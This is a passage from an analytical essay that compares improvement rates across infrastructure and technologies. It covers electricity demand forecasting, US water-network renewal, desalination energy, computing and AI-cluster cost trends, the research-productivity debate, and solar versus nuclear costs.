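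Power plants lose far more energy than power lines do, mostly as waste heat. The efficiency of steam turbogenerators rose by about 1.5% a year over the 20th century, as the first section noted, but most of that gain came early. The figures in *Generation and Transmission/Distribution Losses* imply that American plants converted 32% of their energy input into electricity in 1980 and 33% in 2004, which is an improvement of little more than 0.1% a year. These averages depend partly on how statisticians count the energy input of dams and reactors, so the exact rate isn't reliable. Still, electricity use grew by about 2.3% a year in that period, so almost all of the growth came from building more plants and running existing ones for longer hours.

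Construction costs have followed no single trend, as the earlier contrast between nuclear plants and solar panels suggests.

### How long a transmission line takes

New long-distance lines are now among the slowest parts of the American grid to build. Companies completed fewer than 1,000 miles of line at 345 kilovolts or above in 2024, compared with almost 4,000 miles in 2013. The country has roughly 160,000 miles of high-voltage line, so the 2024 additions lengthened the network by less than 1%.

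Construction takes up only a small part of the wait. The developers of SunZia, a 550-mile line from New Mexico to Arizona, proposed it in 2006 and spent about 17 years on the route, permits, lawsuits and finance before starting construction in 2023. They planned to begin service in 2026, about three years later. In China, builders finished the Changji–Guquan line, which is nearly four times as long, in under four years. That excludes planning, so it is comparable only with SunZia's three planned years of construction. American crews don't seem to be especially slow once they can start.

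SunZia was unusually difficult, but long lines that cross state borders commonly take around ten years from proposal to service. If electricity use grows 2% a year, it rises about 22% in ten years and 40% in 17. Planners therefore have to decide on a line long before they know how much power it will carry, and new power plants may wait years for a connection in the meantime.

### The forecasts of the 1970s

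Utilities faced the same problem with power plants in the early 1970s. A large coal or nuclear plant could take up to ten years to build, so utilities had to order plants based on forecasts of demand. Most extrapolated from past growth, and in 1974 the industry's combined forecast was still for peak demand to grow by more than 7% a year over the next decade. The Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency then in charge of nuclear power, expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000.

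Extrapolation was reasonable given the evidence available. Electricity sales had grown by 7.3% a year from 1960 to 1973, with little variation, and by 9% a year in the decade before that. If sales had kept growing at the 1960–1973 rate, they would have reached 3,455 billion kWh in 1983. Actual sales that year were 2,151 billion kWh, so the extrapolation was 61% too high after ten years. The reactor forecast was off by much more, since the country had about 100 reactors in 2000.

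The forecasters who made these extrapolations implicitly assumed that electricity would stay cheap. Fuel prices jumped after the oil embargo of 1973, and utilities passed the cost on to customers, who cut back. Forecasters then lowered their projected growth rates year after year, but utilities kept completing plants that were already under construction. Capacity rose by 72% between 1970 and 1980, while sales rose by 50%.

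If utilities had kept the same ratio of capacity to sales as in 1970, they would have needed about 506 gigawatts in 1980. They had 579, and the extra 73 gigawatts equaled over a fifth of all capacity in 1970. Some of the extra capacity was needed because air conditioning had made summer peaks sharper in many places, and a grid must have enough capacity to meet peak demand. But output per kilowatt of capacity returned to its 1970 level only in the 1990s, after a long period in which companies built little.

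The best-known failure was the Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities in the Pacific Northwest. It began five reactors in the 1970s and finished one. In 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two of the unfinished reactors, then the largest municipal bond default in American history. This was only part of its losses. Utilities elsewhere abandoned dozens of other reactors, and often charged their customers for part of the work through higher bills.

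Later forecasters were more cautious but still overestimated growth. EIA's 2006 projection, which appears in *Generation and Transmission/Distribution Losses*, put generation in 2025 at 5,240 billion kWh. This implied growth of about 1.35% a year from 2004, far below the rates forecast in the 1970s. Actual generation was 4,430 billion kWh, according to EIA's *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again* (2026), so the projection was 18% too high after two decades. The extrapolation from 1973 had a much larger error after half that time. Actual growth from 2004 was about 0.54% a year, less than half the projected rate.

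By 2013 EIA had adjusted its forecasts to slow growth. It expected no sharp rebound unless a new electricity-using device spread very rapidly, and it suggested electric vehicles as a possible example. Data centres turned out to be a more important source of new demand than that example suggested. EIA's recent baseline projection has demand growing by about 2% a year until 2050, which would raise total use from 4,200 billion to about 6,900 billion kWh. At the average growth rate since 2004, total use would reach only about 4,800 billion kWh.

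## Water networks: near-universal service, flat use and slow renewal

Almost every home in the United States and Britain has had piped water for decades, so their water networks have little room to expand. Americans also take less water from rivers and wells than they did in 1970. A water utility's main task now is to keep old pipes working. Measures suited to a growing network miss much of this work, so they make water supply look like a technology that has stopped developing.

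### How piped water reached homes

Waterworks spread through American cities mostly in the second half of the 19th century. Beach estimates in *Water infrastructure and health in U.S. cities* that about half of the urban population lived in a city with a waterworks by 1866, counting those still under construction, and nearly 95% by 1900. A logistic curve through both points with a ceiling of 100% has a growth duration of about 51 years, close to the 55 years for American railways.

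Homes in a city with a waterworks did not always have a tap. In 1940, only a little over half of American homes, including farmhouses, had complete plumbing, which the Census Bureau's *Historical Census of Housing Tables* define as hot and cold piped water, a bath or shower, and a flush toilet. Vision of Britain's *1951 Census of England and Wales, County Report* and *1961 Census of England and Wales, County Report* give separate counts for taps and toilets.

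| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| US urban population in cities with a waterworks | about 50% in 1866, nearly 95% in 1900 |
| US homes with complete plumbing | just over 50% in 1940, about 67% in 1950, 83% in 1960, 99% in 1990 |
| Households in England and Wales with piped water, including shared taps | 94% in 1951, 98% in 1961 |
| Households in England and Wales with their own flush toilet | 79% in 1951, 87% in 1961, 99% in 1991 |

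Averages hid large regional gaps. In 1951, 13% of Welsh households had no piped water, compared with 5% of English ones. Definitions also changed. Vision of Britain's *% of Households with sole use of a WC* puts the share with their own toilet at 85% in 1971, an apparent fall from 1961, but the census counted only indoor toilets from 1971 onward.

Piped water also created a need for sewers. Households with taps put more water into their cesspools, which then overflowed, sometimes into wells. From the 1870s many Americans connected flush toilets to sewers designed for rainwater. These sewers often emptied close to where the city drew its drinking water. According to the Census Bureau, over a third of American homes still had no flush toilet in 1940, but by 1970 public sewers served the great majority.

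### Health and public finance

American cities first wanted water mainly to fight fires and wash away filth. After a fire destroyed 53 houses and stores in 1825, Boston argued about water sources for two decades and didn't get its own supply until 1848.

Until about 1880, most officials believed that sewer gas spread disease and that dirty drinking water was a lesser problem. The case for a clean source was much clearer once scientists had identified the typhoid and cholera bacteria in the early 1880s. In Beach's example, Newark's typhoid deaths fell by 60% to 70% after the city stopped drawing water from the polluted Passaic River in 1892. Neighbouring Jersey City's death rate stayed high until it also stopped using the river in 1896.

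Cutler and Miller (2006), in *Water, Water Everywhere*, doubt that medical knowledge explains the timing, because people had linked dirty water with disease long before they understood germs. They think the growth of the municipal bond market mattered more. Waterworks were expensive. In 1915, those of large American cities were worth more, on average, than the city's annual revenue. By the 1890s investors considered city bonds very safe, so even small cities could borrow cheaply. But Beach points out that the interest rates in this evidence probably come only from Massachusetts, where cities borrowed at lower rates than in any other state.

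Cutler and Miller's own counts only partly support the finance argument. The number of American waterworks rose from 599 in 1880 to 1,879 in 1890, or 12% a year, the fastest growth of any decade from 1830 onward. Private companies accounted for 60% of that increase, while many states were restricting how much cities could borrow. Public systems then more than doubled in six years, from 806 to 1,690. City borrowing therefore seems to explain the later expansion better than the first surge. The counts also give a village system the same weight as New York's.

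Public money was also important in Britain. According to the economist Chapman, local authorities accounted for over 41% of all public spending by 1890, and much of their spending went on water and sewers.

### Water use since 1950

The United States Geological Survey (USGS) has estimated the country's water withdrawals every five years since 1950. A withdrawal is any water that people take from a river, lake, aquifer or the sea, even if they return it. The table compares rounded USGS estimates with population and inflation-adjusted GDP.

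| Year | Withdrawals (billion gallons a day) | Population (millions) | Gallons per person a day | GDP (1950 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 180 | 151 | 1,190 | 1.0 |
| 1965 | 310 | 194 | 1,600 | 1.8 |
| 1975 | 420 | 216 | 1,940 | 2.5 |
| 1980 | 430 | 230 | 1,870 | 3.0 |
| 2005 | 410 | 301 | 1,360 | 6.5 |
| 2015 | 322 | 325 | 990 | 7.6 |

Water withdrawals grew by 2.9% a year until they peaked in 1980. They stayed near 400 billion gallons a day for the next 25 years and then fell sharply. According to USGS's *Trends in Water Use*, withdrawals in 2015 were at a level not seen since before 1970. Use per person peaked earlier, around 1975, and had fallen by about half by 2015. By 2015, GDP had grown to about 2.6 times its 1980 level while withdrawals had fallen by a quarter, so water use stopped growing with GDP well before electricity use did.

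Power plants took 41% of the water withdrawn in the United States in 2015, while irrigation took 37% and public supply, which includes household taps, took only 12%, according to USGS's *Estimated Use of Water in the United States in 2015*. Withdrawals by power plants grew from about 40 billion gallons a day in 1950 to 210 billion in 1980, which was two thirds of the total increase, and they also account for most of the decline since. Power plants use water mainly for cooling, as data centres now do.

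Many older power plants pump river water past their condensers once and return it warmer. Newer plants usually recirculate their cooling water, so they withdraw far less. The Water Network's *Water Use Across the United States Declines* attributes the 18% fall in power-plant withdrawals between 2010 and 2015 to better cooling systems, plant closures and limits that protect aquatic life. That fall made up about nine tenths of the net decline in all water withdrawals over the same period.

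The fall in withdrawals probably left much less extra water in the rivers than its size suggests. *Summary of estimated water use in the United States in 2015* (Maupin, 2018) reports that power plants consumed only 3% of the water they withdrew that year, mostly through evaporation, while irrigation consumed 62%. Recirculating cooling systems also evaporate more water per unit of electricity than older once-through systems. Irrigation withdrawals have fallen too, from about 150 billion gallons a day in 1980 to 118 billion in 2015, partly because farmers replaced flooding with sprinklers and drip lines, but they rose by 2% between 2010 and 2015.

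Public supply, the water delivered through city mains, fell by 7% between 2010 and 2015 although the population grew by 4%. The Alliance for Water Efficiency's *USGS Summary of Estimated Water Use in the US* reports a fall of 11.5% per person. Better fittings are a major reason. A 1992 federal law limited new toilets to 1.6 gallons a flush, while older models commonly used 3.5 gallons or more. The savings came slowly, as people replaced old toilets and washing machines.

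### Renewal as the relevant rate

Suppose a city with 1,000 miles of water mains has stopped growing. Its network grows by 0% a year whether the utility replaces 20 miles of pipe a year or none, so the growth rate doesn't measure renewal. After 50 years, no pipe would be more than 50 years old if the utility had replaced 20 miles a year, while every pipe would be 50 years older than before if it had replaced none.

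The renewal rate can. If a utility replaces a share r of its mains each year, it needs 1/r years to replace them all.

| Share replaced each year | Replacement cycle | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 200 years | American Society of Civil Engineers, 2017 |
| 0.8% | 125 years | average in a 2018 survey of utilities |
| 1.0% | 100 years | what most utilities aim for |
| 1.3% | 78 years | what the expected life of pipes would require |

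These figures come from *Water Main Break Rates in the USA and Canada* (Barfuss, 2023), the third in a series of surveys by Utah State University. The 2023 survey drew replies from 802 utilities but didn't ask again how fast they were actually replacing pipe. The gap between 125 and 200 years shows how uncertain the actual rate is.

The network is now old enough for its long replacement cycle to do harm. A third of the mains are over 50 years old, and the average age of mains that fail is 53. In 28 years, every pipe now over 50 will have passed the 78 years that utilities expect pipes to last. Replacing that third by then would mean replacing about 1.2% of the network a year, more than most utilities aim for. Utilities said that 19% of their mains were past their useful life but had not been replaced because of a lack of money, up from 8% in 2012 and 16% in 2018.

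Break rates look better, though they are hard to interpret. ASDWA's *New Pipe Study Finds Break Rates Increased 27% in Six Years* (2018) reported that they rose by 27% between the 2012 and 2018 surveys, to 14 breaks per 100 miles a year. By the 2023 survey they had fallen to 11.1, about the same as in 2012.

Barfuss links the recent fall to the removal of cast iron and asbestos cement, whose combined share of the network dropped from 41.1% to 33.3% in five years. If the network's length had stayed fixed, that drop would have required replacing almost 1.6% of all pipe every year. Some of the drop, however, came from new suburbs, which added pipe made of other materials. The latest sample was also nearly three times as large as the previous one and included more small utilities, so part of the apparent improvement may come from the change in sample.

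In these surveys, cast iron pipes break 28.6 times per 100 miles a year and PVC pipes 2.9 times. The difference is partly due to age, since 86% of the cast iron is over 50 years old. The PVC industry's association also supported the 2018 survey, according to Water Finance & Management's *Study*.

### Desalination as a fast component

Seawater desalination has improved much faster than the pipes. In the dominant method, reverse osmosis, pumps force seawater through a membrane that holds back the salt. Penn State's *SWRO and Energy Costs* gives these figures for the electricity needed per cubic metre of fresh water:

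| Year | kWh per cubic metre |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 16 |
| 1980 | 8 |
| 1990 | 5 |
| 2000 | about 3 |
| 2008 | about 2 |

This is a fall of 5.3% a year. Better membranes account for much of it, and devices that recover energy from the pressurised brine also helped. Estimates of the starting point differ. WaterWorld's *Sustainable Solutions Help Low-energy Desalination Power Ahead* puts early systems, from 1978, at about 10 kWh, and Water & Wastes Digest's *A Defense of Desal* gives 7 to 9 kWh for the 1970s. A fall from 8 kWh in 1975 to 2 kWh in 2008 would be about 4% a year, still faster than most improvement rates outside electronics.

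Desalination's energy use can't keep falling like this for long. Thermodynamics sets a minimum of about 1 kWh per cubic metre for separating fresh water from average seawater, however good the equipment. Going from 16 to 2 kWh was an eightfold improvement, but a plant already at 2 kWh can improve at most about twofold.

Progress already seems to have slowed. Purdue University's *Batch design cuts excess energy consumption in reverse osmosis desalination by 82%* describes a 2024 study of 39 plants and notes that energy use has fallen little in recent years. The researchers estimated that the best available equipment could remove 69% of the energy used above the minimum, and future designs 82%. If E is a plant's present energy use and s is the share of the excess removed, the new energy use is

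1 + (E − 1) × (1 − s)

A plant that uses 3 kWh would use 1.62 kWh with the best available equipment and 1.36 kWh with future designs. The 82% saving would therefore cut the plant's total energy use by only 55%. Energy makes up between a third and a little over half of the cost of desalinated water, so the cost would fall by a smaller percentage still.

The inflation-adjusted price that American households pay for water and sewerage has more than doubled since the early 1980s, according to Works in Progress' *The gold plating of American water*. That is a rise of at least 1.6% a year. The article argues that excessive federal rules are to blame, but stricter treatment also means that households are buying a somewhat different product than they were in 1980.

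Replacement speed probably explains part of this divergence. A desalination plant's membranes wear out within about a decade, so its operator can soon install better ones. A utility that replaces 1% of its pipes a year needs a century to install a better type throughout its network. Even if utilities replaced only cast iron, and always with PVC, renewal at that pace would lower the overall break rate each year by about 2.3% of its present level, assuming the other pipes did not deteriorate.

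### Stagnation or satisfied demand

The better explanation for flat water use is that people already have as much water as they want, not that the technology has stalled. If it had stalled, one would expect many homes to lack a supply, or people to get less out of the water they use. But nearly every home in the United States has plumbing, and an efficient toilet does the same job with less than half the water. Higher prices may also have made some households cut back, so the decline may not be entirely a matter of choice.

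The fall in use may also have ended. Utilities in the 2023 survey delivered an average of 143 gallons per person a day, compared with 137 in 2018, though the sample had changed.

Goldsmith (2014), in *The Long-Run Evolution of Infrastructure Services*, recommends judging infrastructure by the service it provides instead of the assets built. By that standard American water supply is a success, but it depends partly on pipes that utilities can't afford to replace, so satisfied demand doesn't explain the pipes' condition. About 11% of the water still leaks out, much the same as in 2018.

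Elsewhere, many people still lack a good supply. Beach cites an estimate that 2.2 billion people, more than a quarter of the world's population, had no safely managed drinking water in 2019. For them, network growth is still a good measure of progress, and networks can grow very fast. About 17% of rural households in India had a tap connection in 2019. By 2025, after a national programme paid for pipes to villages, the government put the share at about 80%. That figure doesn't show whether the water runs every day or is safe to drink.

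## Computing: sustained fast improvement, and the parts that slowed

Computing has improved much faster than any of the networks above. By 2006 a dollar bought about 7 trillion times as much calculation as in 1850, and nearly all of that gain came after the Second World War. But a computer's parts improved at different rates, and improvement in several of them slowed sharply after 2000. Overall performance kept rising, partly because engineers found new uses for the parts that were still improving and partly because companies spent more.

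### The cost of a calculation since 1850

The longest record comes from the economist William Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which compares 253 devices, from adding machines to desktop computers. He measured speed relative to a person with pencil and paper, who needs about seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers. He rated early machines by how fast they could add and later ones by standard tests, including playing chess and simulating fluids. His cost figures combine each machine's price with an estimate of its running costs, adjusted for inflation, but exclude software.

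Between 1850 and 2006, the speed of calculation rose by a factor of about 2 trillion. The amount of calculation a dollar could buy rose by a factor of 7 trillion, and the amount an hour's wages could buy rose by a factor of 73 trillion. The increase was larger for wages because they grew faster than prices.

Computing progressed slowly before the Second World War. In a 1909 test by the manufacturer Burroughs, an adding machine made a clerk six times faster. In 1946 a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four contests out of five. Nordhaus puts the average gain before the 1940s at around 3% a year, about the same as the economy as a whole. His regression on cost alone gives 0.6% a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The early data are poor, and estimates for the same machine can differ by a factor of three.

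Calculators spread quickly even though they improved slowly. Manufacturers had made about 1,500 by 1890 and 910,000 by 1920, so cumulative production grew by 24% a year.

The trend broke around 1944. The table converts Nordhaus's continuous rates into annual ones.

| Period | Yearly rise in calculation per dollar |
|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | 0.6% |
| 1945–1955 | 57% |
| 1955–1965 | 53% |
| 1965–1975 | 44% |
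| 1975–1985 | 24% |
| 1985–1995 | 110% |
| 1995–2006 | 84% |

Fast improvement therefore began about 15 years before the first integrated circuit, so Moore's law can't explain its start. The rate of improvement fell by more than half and then more than quadrupled, and Nordhaus could not explain the slow period.

The price of computers fell more slowly than the price of calculation. In late 2005 a Dell desktop cost $809, including $218 for the processor. The rest paid for disks, ports, software and assembly, whose costs probably fell more slowly.

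### Parts that improved at different rates

The next table shows six measures through their main slowdown. The rates for memory and disks come from typical retail prices and are approximate. Most of the dates are also approximate, because several of the trends faded gradually.

| Measure | Earlier improvement rate | Later improvement rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of chip area | 41% a year | about 26% a year | around 2015 |
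| Clock speed of desktop processors | 33% a year (1981–2004) | 2.5% a year (2004–2024) | 2004 |
| Calculations per kilowatt-hour | 56% a year (1946–2000) | about 31% a year | around 2000 |
| Memory per dollar | about 50% a year (1980–2010) | 15% to 20% a year (2010–2020) | around 2010 |
| Disk storage per dollar | about 60% a year (1980–2009) | 15% to 20% a year (2009–2022) | around 2010 |
| Speed of the fastest supercomputer | 94% a year (1993–2013) | 41% a year (2013–2024) | 2013 |

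Clock speed is the number of steps a processor takes each second. Since 2004 it has improved at about the same rate as US corn yields, while transistor density on the same chips kept doubling every two or three years. A forecaster in 2004 who treated computing as a single technology would have been roughly right about density but badly wrong about clock speed.

The later figure for density assumes a doubling every three years, in line with Intel's move from a two-year to a three-year development cycle. Cost per transistor stopped falling earlier. *Economics after Moore's Law*, a physicist's post on the blog Soft Machines, dates this to about 2011, when chipmakers ran out of room on the chip's surface and began to stand transistors on their sides.

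All six measures slowed within about 15 years of one another, so these closely related technologies seem to have moved together. The causes were only partly the same. Heat stopped clock speeds from rising, while disk makers had trouble storing data reliably in ever smaller magnetic spots. Prices reflect supply and demand as well as technology. For example, memory became much more expensive in late 2025, when AI data centres were buying up supplies.

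### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A transistor uses energy each time it switches, because it has to charge and discharge a tiny capacitor. Its power use is roughly

P = C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance, V the voltage and f the number of switches per second. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens if engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor.

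If a transistor's dimensions and voltage both shrink to 0.7 of their old values, its capacitance also falls to 0.7 and the square of its voltage falls to 0.49, while it can switch 1.43 times as fast. Its power becomes 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or 0.49 of what it was. Its area also falls to 0.49, so a chip of the same size can hold twice as many transistors, each running 43% faster, without producing more heat. This relationship, called Dennard scaling, let chipmakers raise density and speed together for about 30 years.

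It ended because the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and lowering its switching voltage by a tenth of a volt increases the leakage roughly tenfold. Chipmakers therefore stopped at around one volt. With the voltage fixed, the same shrink gives 0.7 × 1 × 1.43, so each transistor uses as much power as before in half the area, and heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation.

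Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz version of its Pentium 4 processor in 2004. Keeping the clock speed fixed only partly solves the heat problem. Heat per square millimetre still rises by 43% with each chip generation, so many chips can't run all their transistors at full speed at once.

### Parallel and specialised chips

From about 2005, chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Two cores can do twice the work of one, but only if the program can be split between them. If a fraction p of the work must be done in sequence, n cores speed up the job by

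speed-up = 1 / (p + (1 − p) / n)

This is Amdahl's law, which uses the same arithmetic as the 100-day project in the first section. With p at 10%, 100 cores make a program about 9 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than 10 times faster. Soft Machines cites a standard test on which processor performance grew by more than 50% a year from 1985 to 2004, then more slowly until 2010.

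Some problems are much less affected by this limit because they grow with the machine. A weather model can cover more points on the map, and each core can handle its own share. If the parallel part grows in proportion to the number of cores while the sequential part stays fixed, 100 cores do about 90 times as much work in the same time. Graphics chips take parallelism furthest, with thousands of simple units performing the same operation on different data. They were designed for games, but they also suit neural networks, which consist mostly of multiplications that a chip can do in parallel.

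Nvidia's V100 AI chip of 2017 can perform 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and its B200 of 2024 can perform about 2,250 trillion, an 18-fold increase, or 51% a year. The increase came from a roughly fivefold rise in transistor density, a doubling of silicon area, and about 1.8 times as many operations per second from each transistor. Power use more than tripled, so operations per watt grew by only 27% a year.

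Parallel and specialised chips delayed the overall slowdown by about a decade. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, took new chip types and cloud computing into account and found that the cost of computation kept to its long-run trend until the mid-2010s and has fallen more slowly since.

### How successive S-curves can look like one exponential

Since 1900, computing has moved from mechanical and electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and then microprocessors. Each technology could improve only so far, but the best available machine kept getting better because newer technologies took over.

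The table shows how this can produce a nearly straight line on a logarithmic chart. Each technology follows a logistic curve with a growth duration of about nine years. Each has a ceiling 100 times higher than the one before and reaches its inflection point 15 years later.

| Year | First technology | Second technology | Third technology | Steady growth of 36% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **50** | 6 | 0.3 | 50 |
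| 5 | **92** | 67 | 4 | 232 |
| 10 | 99 | **759** | 45 | 1,080 |
| 15 | 100 | **5,000** | 553 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 100 | **9,240** | 6,690 | 23,200 |
| 25 | 100 | 9,930 | **75,900** | 108,000 |
| 30 | 100 | 9,990 | **500,000** | 500,000 |

Annual growth in the best performance (in bold) ranges from about 3% to more than 60%. Yet performance never falls below about a third of the steady exponential. That gap would barely show on a chart covering a trillion-fold gain. Nordhaus's figures for each decade vary in much the same way.

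The long-run rate depends on how much better each technology is than the last and how soon it arrives. If the wait between technologies doubled from 15 to 30 years, growth would fall from 36% to about 17% a year, and if no successor arrived, growth would stop.

Long exponential improvement depends on successors arriving before older technologies run out. Engineers at Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947, when vacuum-tube computers had barely started, but aircraft makers had no comparable successor to the jet engine. Optimists argue that companies will keep switching because they can see an old technology running out and have a large market waiting for the next one. This reasonably explains why firms search for successors, but it doesn't show that they will find one.

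The search has also become expensive. The cost of a leading chip factory has tended to double about every four years, so the market must keep growing to pay for the next one. When Soft Machines put the cost at more than $10 billion, only four companies could still make the most advanced chips, and one of them has since dropped out. No replacement for silicon had a clear route to production then, and none has taken over since. But present chips use far more energy per operation than the theoretical minimum, so a much better technology is physically possible.

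### AI clusters: better chips, more chips and more money

The largest AI clusters have grown much faster than chips have improved. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025), a study of 500 systems, found that the performance of the leading ones increased by a factor of 2.5 each year between 2019 and 2025.

| Leading AI clusters, 2019–2025 | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| Total performance | 150% |
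| Number of chips | 60% |
| Performance per chip | 60% |
| Cost of hardware | 90% |
| Performance per dollar, implied by the figures above | about 30% |

The number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year, so they contributed equally to the roughly 2.5-fold annual growth in cluster performance. But the better chips also cost more. Performance per dollar rose by about 30% a year, so higher spending accounts for about 70% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If companies had kept spending constant, cluster performance would have grown by about 30% a year instead of 150%.

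Summit, the US government supercomputer that led the world ranking in 2019, cost roughly $200 million, and El Capitan, the government machine that led it in late 2024, cost about $600 million. The top speed rose about 57% a year over that period, so performance per dollar improved by about 25% to 30% a year. That is close to the figure for AI clusters, although the comparison is inexact because the world ranking uses 64-bit arithmetic, while AI clusters mostly use shorter numbers that need less hardware. Most of the gap between the 57% growth in top speed and the 150% for AI clusters therefore seems to come from faster-growing AI budgets.

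Spending can't grow at this rate for long. In March 2025, the leading cluster, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and about $7 billion worth of hardware. Pilz and colleagues calculated that if the trends continued, the leading cluster's power needs would double every year, and by 2030 it would need 2 million chips costing $200 billion.

### The research effort behind steady progress

Money also pays for the research that makes each chip better. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) asked how much research it took to keep several technologies improving. They define research productivity as the yearly percentage improvement divided by the number of researchers. They usually estimate that number by dividing research spending by the average income of college-educated men, so a firm that spends more on research equipment also counts as having more researchers.

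"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" assumes that chip density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014. Research effort rose 18-fold over that period, so a unit of effort in 2014 produced one-eighteenth as much percentage growth as in 1971. The industry treated the doubling as a target and, until 2015, published a shared roadmap for meeting it. This may help explain why progress stayed so steady as effort rose.

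The pattern in crops and medicine is similar. Where the table gives two figures, the first is based on a narrow count of research and the second on a broad one. For crops, the narrow count covers plant breeding and the broad count adds crop protection. For medicine, the narrow count covers publications on clinical trials and the broad count covers all publications on the disease.

| Field | Period | Research effort multiplied by | Research productivity divided by |
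|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23 or 5.3 | 52 or 12 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23 or 7.3 | 19 or 5.8 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 10.6 or 1.7 | 3.8 or 0.6 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6.1 or 2.0 | 11.7 or 3.8 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9 | 5 |
| Cancer, years of life saved | 1975–2006 | 14 or 3.5 | 4.8 or 1.2 |
| Breast cancer, years of life saved | 1975–2006 | 16 or 5.9 | 23 or 8.2 |
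| Heart disease, years of life saved | 1968–2011 | 24 or 5.1 | 25 or 5.3 |

Cotton is the exception, because its research productivity rose on the broad count. Clancy, who reviews research on innovation, also notes that research on cotton and wheat stayed roughly constant for long periods. In cancer research, productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. Each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, compared with just over one year in 2006. Publications are a weak measure of effort, though, since researchers may have split their work into more papers.

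Bloom and colleagues also found that research productivity declined in more than 85% of the listed companies they examined. For the US economy as a whole, they estimate that research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. At that pace, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

### The dispute over measuring effort

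The 18-fold figure for chips depends heavily on which research spending Bloom and colleagues count. When they weight each firm's research by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, the increase is 8-fold. A broader count gives 26-fold, and Intel alone gives 347-fold, because it was a tiny company in 1971. In a January 2017 draft, they put the increase at 75-fold. All of these estimates show an increase, but its size is very uncertain.

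In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues tested whether adjustments could eliminate the increase in research effort. They halve the 8-fold estimate, assuming that much semiconductor research now concerns products such as solar cells and sensors. They then divide by four for a loss of talented researchers to software, and by two again because older firms are more bureaucratic, which leaves half as much effort as in 1971. They consider this outcome very unlikely and offer it only as a test of robustness. The adjustment for talent is the weakest step, because it extrapolates from a study of mathematically gifted children and because the original method already gives less weight to researchers who earn less.

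Their other main objection is to measuring progress in percentages. Chipmakers were adding over a million times as many transistors per chip each year in 2014 as in 1971, so if an "idea" adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity has risen about 64,000-fold. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* also asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. This is a good objection to the claim that ideas are harder to find, but it matters less for comparing growth rates between technologies, where the question is how much research it takes to sustain them. Guzey and colleagues also note that the medical cases measure progress in added years of life instead of percentage growth, so those results aren't directly comparable with the ones for chips.

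In agriculture, Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object to dividing each year's growth by the same year's researchers, because research builds up a stock of knowledge that raises yields over many years. If effort is growing, this method divides the results of older, smaller budgets by today's larger ones and may exaggerate the decline in research productivity. A newer study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026), tracks American firms over 45 years and finds that patents per unit of research have increased. But patents vary greatly in value, and firms may file more of them for legal reasons.

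### How much of the gap between fields is spending?

Differences in research growth don't come close to explaining why transistor density grew by 41% a year and corn yields by about 2%. Bloom and colleagues' figures show that chip research grew by 6.8% a year, compared with 7.8% for corn breeding, or 4.2% if crop protection is included. These figures only partly support their suggestion that research grew faster in semiconductors than anywhere else in the economy.

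Their model attributes most of the gap to how quickly research gets harder as a technology improves. In a steady state,

growth rate of the technology = growth rate of research effort / β

where β measures how fast returns diminish. They estimate β at 0.2 for chips, 4.5 to 7.2 for corn and 3.4 for the whole economy. In this model, permanently doubling the level of research effort eventually multiplies the technology's performance by 2^(1/β) relative to its previous path. That is a factor of 32 for chip density but only 10% to 17% for corn yields. More money would therefore have helped corn, but nowhere near enough to match chips.

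The low β for chips depends on measuring progress by density. Clock speed, another property of the same chips, has risen by only 2.5% a year since 2004. If research effort kept growing by 6.8% a year, β for clock speed would be about 2.7, close to the estimate for the whole economy.

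## Solar panels and nuclear plants: the same product at different rates of progress

A kilowatt-hour from a reactor does the same job as one from a solar panel, so the two technologies are easier to compare than chips and corn. They are also about the same age. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells found their first practical use on a satellite in 1958. Since then, solar panels have become thousands of times cheaper, while nuclear plants in several countries have become more expensive.

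### Two cost histories

Farmer and Lafond put the cost of a watt of solar capacity at $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars, a fall of almost 13% a year. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) gives a figure of about $0.26 for 2023, in 2020 dollars, so after inflation costs kept falling by about 12% a year.

These figures cover only the panel, or module. The rest of a solar plant, called the balance of system, includes frames, wiring, labour and permits. Its cost has fallen about as fast as that of modules since 2000, when the data begin. But it now costs more than the modules, at $300 to $900 per kilowatt compared with $260.

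Nuclear costs have mostly risen. In Farmer and Lafond's data, electricity from new American reactors became two or three times as expensive over the decades, with large differences between plants. France's national audit office put construction costs, in 2010 prices, at about €1,070 per kilowatt for Fessenheim, which opened in the late 1970s, and at €1,370 and €2,060 for the last two plants of the same programme, which opened around 2000. That is a rise of 1% to 3% a year.

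| | Solar | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Amount installed worldwide | about 1 gigawatt in 2000, about 1,900 in 2024 (37% a year) | about 350 gigawatts in 2000, about 380 in 2024 (0.3% a year) |
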